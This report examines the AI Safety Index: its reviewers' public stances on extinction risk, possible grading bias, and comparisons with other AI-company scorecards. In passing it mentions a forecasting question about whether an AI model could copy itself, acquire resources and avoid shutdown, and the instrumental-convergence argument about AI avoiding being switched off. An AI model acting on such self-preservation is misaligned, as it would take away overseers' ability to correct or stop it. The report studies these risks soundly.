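Three public statements give the best evidence of the reviewers' views on AI risk. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a pause, and for a government moratorium if companies would not stop. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called in one sentence for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The third is the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the index also uses as an indicator.

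| Reviewer | Pause letter (2023) | Extinction statement (2023) | Superintelligence Statement (2025) | Other public positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Praised the index for holding companies accountable (2024) |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | Doubts that current methods can ever guarantee safety (2024) |
| David Krueger | Signed | Signed | Not found | Called companies' lack of a plan "horrifying" (2024) and "scandalous" (2026) |
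| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Not found | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Not found | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Sharon Li | Not found | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Tegan Maharaj | Not found | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Robert Trager | Not found | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Yi Zeng | Not found | Signed | Not found | Not found |
| Jessica Newman | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
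| Sneha Revanur | Not found | Not found | Not found | Her organisation wrote an open letter with the institute (2023) |

The entries in the pause letter column come from two copies of the signature list posted soon after the letter was published, in Losey's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) and Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). The longer copy has about 1,340 names, while the institute counts 31,810 signatures, so "Not found" does not mean that a reviewer refused to sign. Both copies include Bengio, Russell and Krueger. A copy is weaker evidence than the original, but all three men also signed the extinction statement.

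The blanks for the Superintelligence Statement are even less informative, because the institute now counts 134,015 signatures and press coverage concentrated on the famous signatories. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Bengio and Russell are among the first names on the statement's front page.

Revanur's own signature does not turn up anywhere, but her position is public. In October 2023, fourteen months before she first graded companies for the institute, her organisation (then called Encode Justice) and the institute published a joint open letter asking for three US policies on AI.

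Signatories of the extinction statement have made up a majority of every panel, holding five of seven seats in December 2024, four of six in July 2025, six of eight in December 2025 and six of seven in July 2026. One of them, Krueger, also initiated the statement, according to his July 2026 biography from the Future of Life Institute. If he grades Information Sharing, where company leaders' signatures on the statement count as evidence, he is grading companies partly on whether their leaders endorsed a statement he initiated.

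### What a signature shows

A signature on the extinction statement shows that someone takes the risk seriously, but not how likely they think it is. Someone could sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Signing also doesn't separate the reviewers from the companies they grade, since the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, as did two co-founders of xAI. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

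Those three chief executives run the three companies at the top of the index. Worried reviewers may be rewarding worried executives, but a simpler explanation is that executives who believe in a danger spend more on preventing it, which is what the index is supposed to measure. Favoritism also doesn't explain the grade for xAI, which received a failing grade in July 2026 even though Elon Musk signed the pause letter and two of his co-founders signed the extinction statement.

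The pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement commit their signatories to more, but signatories disagree with outsiders, and perhaps with each other, about what they signed. Russell described the Superintelligence Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", The Daily Beast reported, and said it simply proposed to require adequate safety measures. thezvi also thinks a reasonable version of the policy would not slow AI development much over the next few years. A reader who took the word "prohibition" literally would think Russell's position more drastic than he does.

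The pause letter's signatories also asked for independent outside audits, watermarking of AI output and liability for harm. Reviewers have since criticised companies for lacking independent audits, and the institute has credited Google DeepMind for its watermarking. The three reviewers who signed the letter therefore agreed with some of the index's criteria before the index existed. Many people who think extinction is very unlikely would also agree with those criteria, so this is only weak evidence of a slanted panel.

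### What reviewers said when the grades came out

Some reviewers have commented on the companies in the same announcements that carry their grades. In December 2024, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) quoted Krueger calling it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders predict AI could end humanity have no strategy to prevent it. In July 2026, he called their lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", though he welcomed recent gestures by chief executives towards coordinating a slowdown. Later that month, he told Fortune (2026) that it would be "insane" to hand control of AI development to a system that was not clearly aligned (reliably pursuing the goals its developers intend).

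Russell's remarks were calmer, but one of them matters more for the grades. In 2024, he said that nothing the companies were doing provided "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". He doubted that anyone could provide one for AI built as "giant black boxes", and said that the current direction might be "a dead end". If it is, no company that builds AI in the usual way can have a good plan for controlling it. A reviewer who firmly believed this could give every company an F in Existential Safety, whatever the grading sheets showed. Russell said only that a dead end was possible, and nobody outside the institute knows what grades he gave.

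In July 2026, by contrast, he made a claim that readers can check against companies' written policies, even if they have no opinion about extinction. He acknowledged "good work being done on AI safety", but said that companies had backed away from promises to release systems only with adequate protections.

Remarks published with an edition come after its grading, so they cannot have affected its grades. But Krueger had said "horrifying" in public before he graded three more times. A reviewer who has made a statement like that may find it awkward to give the same companies a B the following year, though his harsh judgment may also be correct both times. The institute could avoid the question by publishing the grades without quotations from the reviewers.

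### How the panel compares with the field

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. About 68% thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

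These results place the panel on the worried side of the field but not on its fringe. A researcher with the median view could easily sign the extinction statement. As far as the public record shows, the panel includes none of the many researchers who think the risk is close to zero. Only about 15% of the people invited answered the survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, so the share of doubters could be larger than the survey found.

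More recent surveys also find a divided field. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56% of 1,013 US experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Fifty-six percent of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

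Expert opinion may have changed since then. In July 2026, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune, several outside experts believe the incident may have crossed the highest risk threshold in OpenAI's policies.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict rare events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade each other with written arguments. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For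 an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The two groups' forecasts moved only slightly closer over the months of argument.

To study the disagreement directly, the institute brought together 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The concerned group, all experts on the subject, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the roughly twenty-point gap by only about one percentage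 point.

The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause severe harm in the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things might go wrong. A sceptic of this kind on the index's panel might grade a company that ignores its whistleblowers no more leniently than Krueger would.

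### Does worry come from expertise or from selection?

Critics of the panel have a reasonable case. The sponsor campaigns on existential risk and invited reviewers who mostly share its concern, and those reviewers concluded that the companies were not concerned enough. This choice of reviewers could affect the grades even if everyone involved was honest. Eleven researchers sceptical of existential risk would probably have graded some companies' plans more gently.

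The reply is that concern about a danger is part of knowing about it. Toxicologists worry more than most people about certain chemicals, but they still belong on chemical safety panels. Field's survey gives this some support, since the experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. Only 21% of his respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help AI systems achieve very different goals.

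But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, which could explain the same finding. Similarly, the AI experts in the forecasting tournament were far more worried than the superforecasters, who had better forecasting records but knew less about AI. The experts may have understood something the superforecasters missed, or people who were already alarmed may be more likely to become experts on AI risk.

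In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions and found that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached it that July. The experts were less wrong about AI, but the institute found no clear link between a participant's accuracy on short-term questions and their forecast of long-term risk.

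### Can absolute standards keep forecasts out of the grades?

The index's defenders also reply that reviewers grade against fixed standards. Whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy, for example, doesn't depend on the reviewer's views on extinction risk. This argument works well for much of the index, because most of the evidence in Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing concerns documents and actions, such as whether a company has disclosed its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model).

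The reply is much weaker when reviewers must judge whether something is adequate. Suppose that a company's plan would remove 90% of the risk from its AI, and that two reviewers agree that any risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable. If, for simplicity, we apply the 2024 study's figures to this one company, the concerned reviewer starts with a risk of 20%, so the plan leaves 2%, twenty times the limit. The sceptic starts with 0.12%, so the plan leaves 0.012%, well within the limit. The concerned reviewer therefore fails the company and the sceptic passes it, even though they agree on the standard and on how well the plan works.

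Krueger's remark in 2024 suggests a way around this. He criticised companies for having no strategy against a danger that their own leaders predict. A sceptic could accept that criticism, because it depends only on what the leaders believe. If Sam Altman thinks that AI could cause extinction, he ought to have a credible plan for preventing it. But this standard would not apply to Mistral, whose chief executive dismisses these warnings, and a company could avoid a bad grade by denying the danger.

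The published scores give some evidence that reviewers worried about AI risk don't grade harshly across the board. In December 2025, when six of the eight reviewers had signed the extinction statement, the panel gave Anthropic an A- for Information Sharing and a D for Existential Safety. Reviewers who wanted to punish AI companies would be unlikely to give an A- to a company building the technology that worries them most. The D could be explained equally well by worried reviewers grading existential safety too strictly or by companies doing worst on the problem they find hardest.

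### How medical panels treat strong opinions

Medical organisations have argued for years about whether an expert's opinions should count as a conflict of interest. The American College of Chest Physicians tried one of the strictest policies when it revised its guidelines on preventing blood clots. *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (Guyatt, Akl and colleagues, 2010) describes the plan, which gave intellectual conflicts the same weight as financial ones. A doctor had an intellectual conflict if, for example, she had written a study on which a recommendation depended. She could discuss the evidence but not help decide that recommendation. Someone trained in research methods, with no important conflict, led each chapter.

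The policy was hard to enforce. When Neumann, Akl and colleagues examined the panel's anonymous votes in 2013, they found that experts with conflicts often voted anyway.

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argued that opinions should not be treated as conflicts of interest. Everyone has beliefs, they pointed out, and nobody can give them up the way they can sell shares. Rules about intellectual conflicts can also distract from financial conflicts and exclude people for who they are. They thought a better remedy was a panel whose members have different interests and perspectives.

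The chest physicians' rule would be unworkable for the index as it stands. A reviewer who had signed a statement that counts towards a company's grade would have to stand aside from that item, and because reviewers give one grade for a whole domain, she would have to skip Information Sharing. Six of the seven reviewers in July 2026 signed the extinction statement, and the seventh, Revanur, has an organisation that campaigns on the AI laws the same domain covers, so nobody would be left to grade it.

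Changing the evidence that reviewers grade would be much easier than changing the panel. The institute could remove signatures on open letters from the grading sheets and publish them separately as plain facts. Reviewers could then grade the rest of the domain without marking companies on whether their leaders share the reviewers' views. For Existential Safety, where evidence is harder to separate from opinion, Bero and Grundy's remedy seems better. Adding one or two knowledgeable sceptics to the panel would make the result harder for critics to dismiss.

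### What one reviewer can change

Adding a sceptic would change the scores less than critics might expect. If the institute replaced a reviewer with someone who grades every company one full point higher, such as a C instead of a D, the effect would depend on how many people grade each domain and how many domains the new reviewer grades.

| Reviewers per domain | Rise in the domain mean | Rise in the overall score, one domain | Rise in the overall score, all six domains |
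|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

These changes can change a company's letter grade. Anthropic's July 2026 score of 2.66 would become 2.72, a B-, if the newcomer graded a single domain with two other people. With seven reviewers in the domain, it would be 2.68, still a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 would rise to about 2.30, on the boundary between a C and a C+.

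The order at the top is much more stable. Even if the newcomer showed extreme favouritism, giving the extra point only to OpenAI in every domain, and only three people graded each domain, OpenAI would reach 2.61 and still be behind Anthropic.

### What a shared leaning can change

If reviewers' errors are independent and typically about 0.7 points, the average of three reviewers will typically be off by 0.4 points and the average of seven by 0.26. But if every reviewer grades half a point too strictly, the average will be half a point too low regardless of the panel's size.

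Suppose the July 2026 panel was half a point too strict in every domain. Anthropic's score should then have been 3.16, a B, and OpenAI's 2.78, a B-. If the panel was too strict only in Existential Safety, the correction is a sixth as large. Anthropic would have had 2.74 and OpenAI 2.36, so each would still have gone up a letter grade. Anthropic's lead stays at 0.38 in both cases because the two scores rise by the same amount.

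This holds only if the leaning applies equally to all companies, and it might not, for two reasons. The first is that grades cannot go below F. Suppose three reviewers each give one company a D, for an average of 1.0, and give another company two Fs and a B-, for an average of 0.9. If all three reviewers become a full point stricter with both companies, the first company's average falls to 0. The second company's B- becomes a C-, so its average falls only to 0.57, which puts it ahead. This could matter for the companies at the bottom of the index, where scores are low and close together.

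The second reason is that worried reviewers may not be equally strict with every company. They might be harsher on companies with the most powerful models, which they consider the most dangerous, or kinder to companies whose leaders talk about risk the way they do. Anthropic fits both descriptions, so it is hard to guess which way its grade would move. A shared preference for Anthropic over OpenAI of 0.38 points in every domain, slightly more than one grade step, would account for Anthropic's whole lead. A preference only in Existential Safety would have to be 2.3 points, more than the difference between an F and a C.

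### Testing for an effect

As a first test, the institute could publish the grades it already has from each edition under anonymous labels, so that readers could see how much reviewers disagree without learning who gave which grade. It could also show each company's score with its strictest and most lenient reviewers left out. A wide spread in the Existential Safety grades would make a shared leaning among the panel less likely, though close agreement would not prove one.

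To match the grades to reviewers' views, the institute could ask each reviewer for a forecast before grading, such as the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and publish it next to their anonymous grades. Ranges would be safer than exact numbers, because the institute promised confidentiality and a reader might recognise Russell or Krueger from an extreme forecast. Seven reviewers are also too few for a firm answer, because the correlation between forecasts and grades would have to be about 0.75 or stronger before chance became an unlikely explanation.

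Outsiders could run a better experiment without the institute's help, because the grading sheets are public. They could recruit experts who are worried about existential risk and experts who are not, and ask both groups to grade the same companies from the same sheets. If graders' averages typically vary by about 0.7 points, the experiment would need about 31 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a point, and about 85 to detect the smaller difference of one grade step. That is a lot of experts, but each could grade only the Existential Safety sheets, which have 36 entries (four indicators for each of nine companies).

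## Who does the grading in other AI scorecards?

Three other scorecards rate many of the same companies as the AI Safety Index but don't use an invited panel. Staff at SaferAI, the nonprofit that supplies some of the index's evidence, rate companies' safety frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman scored companies by himself for his website, AI Lab Watch. A team of university researchers scores the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their models. The university team has the most careful procedure, though disclosure is only one part of safety. For SaferAI and the university team, the scorers' views probably affect the results more through the choice of criteria and weights than through individual scores.

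### Staff, one author and a university team

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's current ratings, which the team revised in early 2026. The team assessed 12 companies against 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and a second scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed every score. Because the reviewers started from a colleague's score and reasons, they were probably better at spotting inconsistencies between companies than at noticing if the first scorer had been too strict with all of them.

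All six authors worked for SaferAI, which in effect chooses its scorers by hiring them. According to Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, its staff include people who have worked in risk management, in aviation engineering and at the OECD. Many of the team were junior, and most of the senior people had gained their experience outside AI.

Stein-Perlman (2025) chose the criteria for AI Lab Watch and scored seven companies on them. He states on the site that he is worried about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe. In his announcement of the current version, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader called the percentages guesswork and asked what a score of 37% would mean. Because Stein-Perlman was the only scorer, there is no second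 set of scores to show how much the numbers depend on his judgment. He published this version in May 2025 and, according to his notice, stopped maintaining the site that September.

The transparency index covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Five of the eight authors were at Stanford, and the others were at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Two team members scored each indicator separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

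The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 items. Each item has only two possible scores, so some of that agreement would happen by chance. Companies earned about 31% of the available points in the first round, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly three quarters of the way from that figure to 100%. SaferAI reports no comparable figure, and neither does the Future of Life Institute for its panel.

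| | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | Staff | Stein-Perlman | University researchers who run the index |
| Scorers per item | One, with two reviewers | One | Two, separately |
| Funding | Funders in AI safety, with no full public list | $371,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2025 | The acknowledgments name no funder |
| Declared interests | Helped G42 to write its framework | The author's worry about AI catastrophe | Ties to companies, listed author by author |
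| Company response | No stage in the published process | Informal corrections | Every company sees its scores and can reply |
| Advisers | Include a former Microsoft government-affairs director | None named | A board of five |

### How much the rubric decides

A detailed rubric leaves scorers less room for their own views. SaferAI breaks each criterion into a checklist and scores it at one of seven levels from 0% to 100%. For each score, its staff publish a quotation from the company's framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. A reader who thinks Meta deserved more than 41% for risk modelling can find the passage behind the score and argue about it, while one who disagrees with a C for a whole domain of the AI Safety Index has much less to go on.

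But the staff also wrote the rubric. They took its 65 criteria from a risk management framework that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the six authors had helped to write that framework. The staff weighted the criteria by their own judgement of importance and gave equal weight to four groups of criteria: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

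Those weights determined first place. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. OpenAI was ahead in two dimensions, but Anthropic led by 14 points in governance. If governance had counted for less than about a fifth of the total instead of a quarter, OpenAI would have come first. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, also because of governance. It would have fallen behind Meta and Google DeepMind on the other three dimensions alone.

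The same problem arises within governance. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk and 10% for its advisory committee on safety, while OpenAI scored 0% and 90%. Whoever set the weights of these two items therefore influenced which company scored higher, even if the scorers read both frameworks perfectly.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published. The current ones cover only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more than small ones. SaferAI grades whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good, and it scores firm promises higher than vague ones. When xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in August 2025, its scores on those criteria fell. This is a sensible way to grade promises, but Stelling and colleagues accept that it can underrate a company that does more than it writes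 down.

The standard a scorecard uses affects how high companies score even more than how they rank. An older scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, compared companies with 42 policies that the UK government had published in October 2023. The best company met 82% of them, while SaferAI's best score is 34%. On AI Lab Watch, no company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its models from the most capable state hackers. These scorecards cover different years and documents, but most of the gap surely comes from differences in what their designers thought companies should do.

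Fifteen researchers worked on the Cambridge centre's scorecard, and they published the spreadsheet so that anyone could enter different scores and see how the totals changed. SaferAI could do the same with its weights, which readers mostly have to take on trust.

### Can a company dispute its score?

The transparency team sends each company its provisional scores and gives it a week to respond. Emails and video calls often follow. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The final average was 40.7, so nearly a quarter of it came from this stage.

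Part of that rise presumably came from companies releasing information the team could not have found, but some of it came from correcting what the scorers had missed. Companies do not get to check the AI Safety Index's grading sheets before the grading, so the sheets may have similar gaps, especially for the four companies that ignored the 2026 survey.

A right of reply favours companies that have the staff to use it and want to. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the transparency index, and they scored about twice as high on average as the six whose evidence the team gathered. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because only a company can supply some of the information, though more secretive companies may also be less willing to take part. Ten of the 23 companies they approached did not take part, and one of these said its team was too busy.

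SaferAI describes no stage at which companies comment before publication. It has less need for one, since a company cannot add evidence to a framework it has already published, but a company could still point out that a scorer had misread a sentence. It might also catch inconsistencies in the scores. G42 gets 38% for governance and Google DeepMind 11% in the results tables, but 42% and 12% in the discussion. These differences look like leftovers from an earlier round of scoring and are too small to matter much, though G42 came third because of its governance score.

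### Funders and declared ties

Stanford's transparency index has by far the fullest statement of conflicts. It covers all eight authors, four of whom have worked for a company that the index grades. One was a Meta employee until 2020, one did two internships at Google, and one was a postdoctoral researcher at Google more than a decade ago. The fourth joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. The AI Safety Index's reviewers come from similar university departments, which makes it more likely that fuller biographies would show such jobs for some of them too.

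The researchers also declare that their Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and IBM. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions, and Google scored 41. A simpler explanation for IBM's score is that it wrote its own report and followed the team's example answers almost line by line, though it is fair to ask about the partnership. Anyone can check whether IBM disclosed what the indicators require.

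The statement omits one possible conflict of interest. The team built a search agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to look for evidence on the six companies that had not sent reports, and Anthropic was one of the six. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. The team checked everything the agent found, and nothing suggests that it searched harder for evidence on Anthropic. But finding more evidence can only help a company, so it would have been better to use a second developer's model as well.

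SaferAI discloses that it contributed to G42's framework, and repeats this beside the results. Staff who helped write a document are likely to approve of its contents, and they may have written it with criteria like SaferAI's in mind. G42 could have deserved its rank and still had an advantage over companies without that help. SaferAI could have avoided this problem by leaving G42 out of the ranking or having outsiders score it.

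SaferAI is less open about its funding. Manifund reports that SaferAI cannot publish a detailed list of its funders but has "multiple institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety space". Some of the funding is public, including grants from Jaan Tallinn, a director of the Future of Life Institute. He also funded AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman had launched as an unfunded project with no affiliations. A donor can support a scorecard without influencing its scores, but readers cannot check whether any of the undisclosed funders has a stake in a company SaferAI grades.

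### A proposal that nobody seems to have used

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a grading method that would not depend on one organisation's staff or panel. It sets out seven criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F. The rubric is meant for governments, academics and civil society, and the paper suggests applying it through surveys, Delphi studies or audits.

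In a survey, experts grade separately and an organiser combines the results, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute does. A Delphi study adds further rounds, in which experts see each other's anonymous grades and reasons and can then change their own. Someone who has overlooked a clause in a framework can correct the mistake, but people may also drift towards the majority view just because it is the majority's. In an audit, the assessor examines the company itself. Of the three methods, only an audit could show whether a company follows its framework, but the company has to let the auditor in and may well be paying for the audit.

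None of these procedures settles who picks the experts or the auditor. Alaga and colleagues admit that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that the judgement required could limit how many people can credibly apply them. They also thought that graders might struggle to tell the six grades apart. The seven criteria are broad, so the grades depend heavily on who assigns them, as they do in the AI Safety Index. SaferAI's 65 narrow criteria reduce this dependence but give more power to whoever wrote them.

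No published scorecard appears to have used the rubric. Stelling and colleagues describe it as a proposal that its authors did not apply. Stelling and colleagues chose not to apply it either, because a criterion like robustness does not specify which practices would satisfy it. They expect frameworks that do well on their own criteria to do well on the rubric too. This would be easy to test, since the frameworks are public. A dozen experts could grade the same 12 documents with the rubric, and if G42 still came third, its score would look much more reliable.

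The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which published the rubric, also has a useful policy on conflicts of interest. People with a moderate or strong conflict should stay out of a decision, and those with a strong one should not offer opinions on it either. One reason the policy gives for this care is that the chair of the centre's advisory board also worked at Google DeepMind. None of the scorecards here publishes a rule with levels like these. For the AI Safety Index, such a rule would let a reviewer with a moderate tie to a company comment on that company without grading it.

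### Do the scorecards rank companies the same way?

Five companies appear in the latest editions of the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and the transparency index. The table gives their scores, with their ranks among the five in brackets.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI | Transparency index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 46 (1st) |
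| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 35 (3rd) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 41 (2nd) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | 21% (3rd) | 31 (4th) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5th) | 16% (5th) | 14 (5th) |

The AI Safety Index ranks the five companies in the same order as each of the other two scorecards, except for one swapped pair of neighbours in each case. Two random orderings of five companies would be that close only about 4% of the time, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. The scorecards may all be measuring safety, but they may also be rewarding companies that publish long and careful documents, because all three rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. A company with good documents and poor conduct would score well on all three.

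AI Lab Watch is harder to compare because its ranking of the companies changes from one category to the next. Anthropic led on sharing information about risks with 35%, while xAI scored 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. On planning for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind led with 26%, Anthropic scored 14%, and no other company scored above 1%.

SaferAI's work feeds into the Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. This overlap probably doesn't explain the order at the top, though, because SaferAI's own scores put Anthropic and OpenAI only one percentage point apart.

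A shared funder does not guarantee agreement either. Tallinn has funded both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, yet SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard covers. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, whereas AI Lab Watch also gives credit for work such as safety research. A common funder is more likely to produce a shared idea of which practices matter, and comparing the rankings cannot reveal that, because every company is graded on the same list of practices.

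The transparency index is the best available check on the others because different people wrote its criteria, and most of those criteria cover topics like training data, computing power and how people use the models. It also ranks Anthropic first and xAI last among the five. But Anthropic's score of 46 is well below the scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which the AI Safety Index doesn't grade.

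## Do companies, journalists and the public see the panels as neutral?

AI companies have complained about what the AI Safety Index measures, but in the replies that journalists have published, they do not attack the reviewers or the Future of Life Institute, which chose them. Most journalists present the reviewers as independent experts, and about half mention that the institute campaigns on AI. The public's view is harder to establish. Experiments in other fields suggest that scientists can often take a public position without losing credibility, but that people trust even careful work less when its sponsor has an interest in the result.

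### Which companies answer the survey

Companies show some of their attitude to the index by answering the institute's survey or ignoring it.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | 2 of 6 |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta | 3 of 7 |
| Dec 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta | 5 of 8 |
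| Jul 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | 5 of 9 |

In the first edition, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed the Future of Life Institute to documents they had already published. The institute reported that OpenAI "decided not to support this project" but did not give the company's reason. OpenAI has answered every survey since, starting in July 2025, when three companies responded (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

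Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest in taking part at first and that the higher participation is a sign that they "care". He has an obvious interest in that explanation, and there are others. The institute has made the survey easier to answer by cutting it from 85 questions in 2024 to 35 in 2026. It has also tied grades to participation, taking one grade step from companies that did not engage in 2024 and later making participation an indicator. A company could therefore answer to get a better grade, whether or not it sees the graders as neutral.

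The institute's press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), said that five leading companies had participated for the first time and called this "a win for transparency". Five was the most so far, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not participated before.

In each of the last two editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Kulp (2025), in the Fortune article *It's 'kind of jarring'*, lists the December 2025 order as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai, followed by the three that had not replied. In July 2026, Meta answered and rose to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell to seventh. Answering probably helps a company's ranking, but companies with more to show are also more willing to answer. A company that expects to fail has little reason to spend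 staff time on a questionnaire, even if it considers the panel fair.

A company's silence is hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute notes that July 2026 was the first time xAI had not submitted a response, and gives no reason. xAI had come fourth in the previous edition, so a humiliating grade probably doesn't explain it. Mistral had never been graded before, and Tegmark told AFP, in a story published by NDTV, that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times".

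Survey answers do not always contain much information. In 2024, Zhipu AI replied "Not convenient to disclose" to several questions, including one about the powers of its board. xAI answered a question about internal bodies that review releases with "Not E's style". Asked whether it had an internal audit team, it replied, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening." Both companies got a C for Transparency & Communication, the highest grade in that domain, although xAI failed four of the other five domains. The penalty for not engaging does not fully explain their lead, because one more grade step would have raised Anthropic only from a D+ to a C-.

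### What companies have said in public

Mistral has made the most specific public objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so business customers can run the models themselves and add their own safety controls. The company also warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

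The objection has some basis. One indicator in Current Harms asks whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own data. A developer can hardly prevent that once it has published the weights. In 2024, reviewers also criticised Meta for publishing its models' weights, because bad actors could remove the safeguards.

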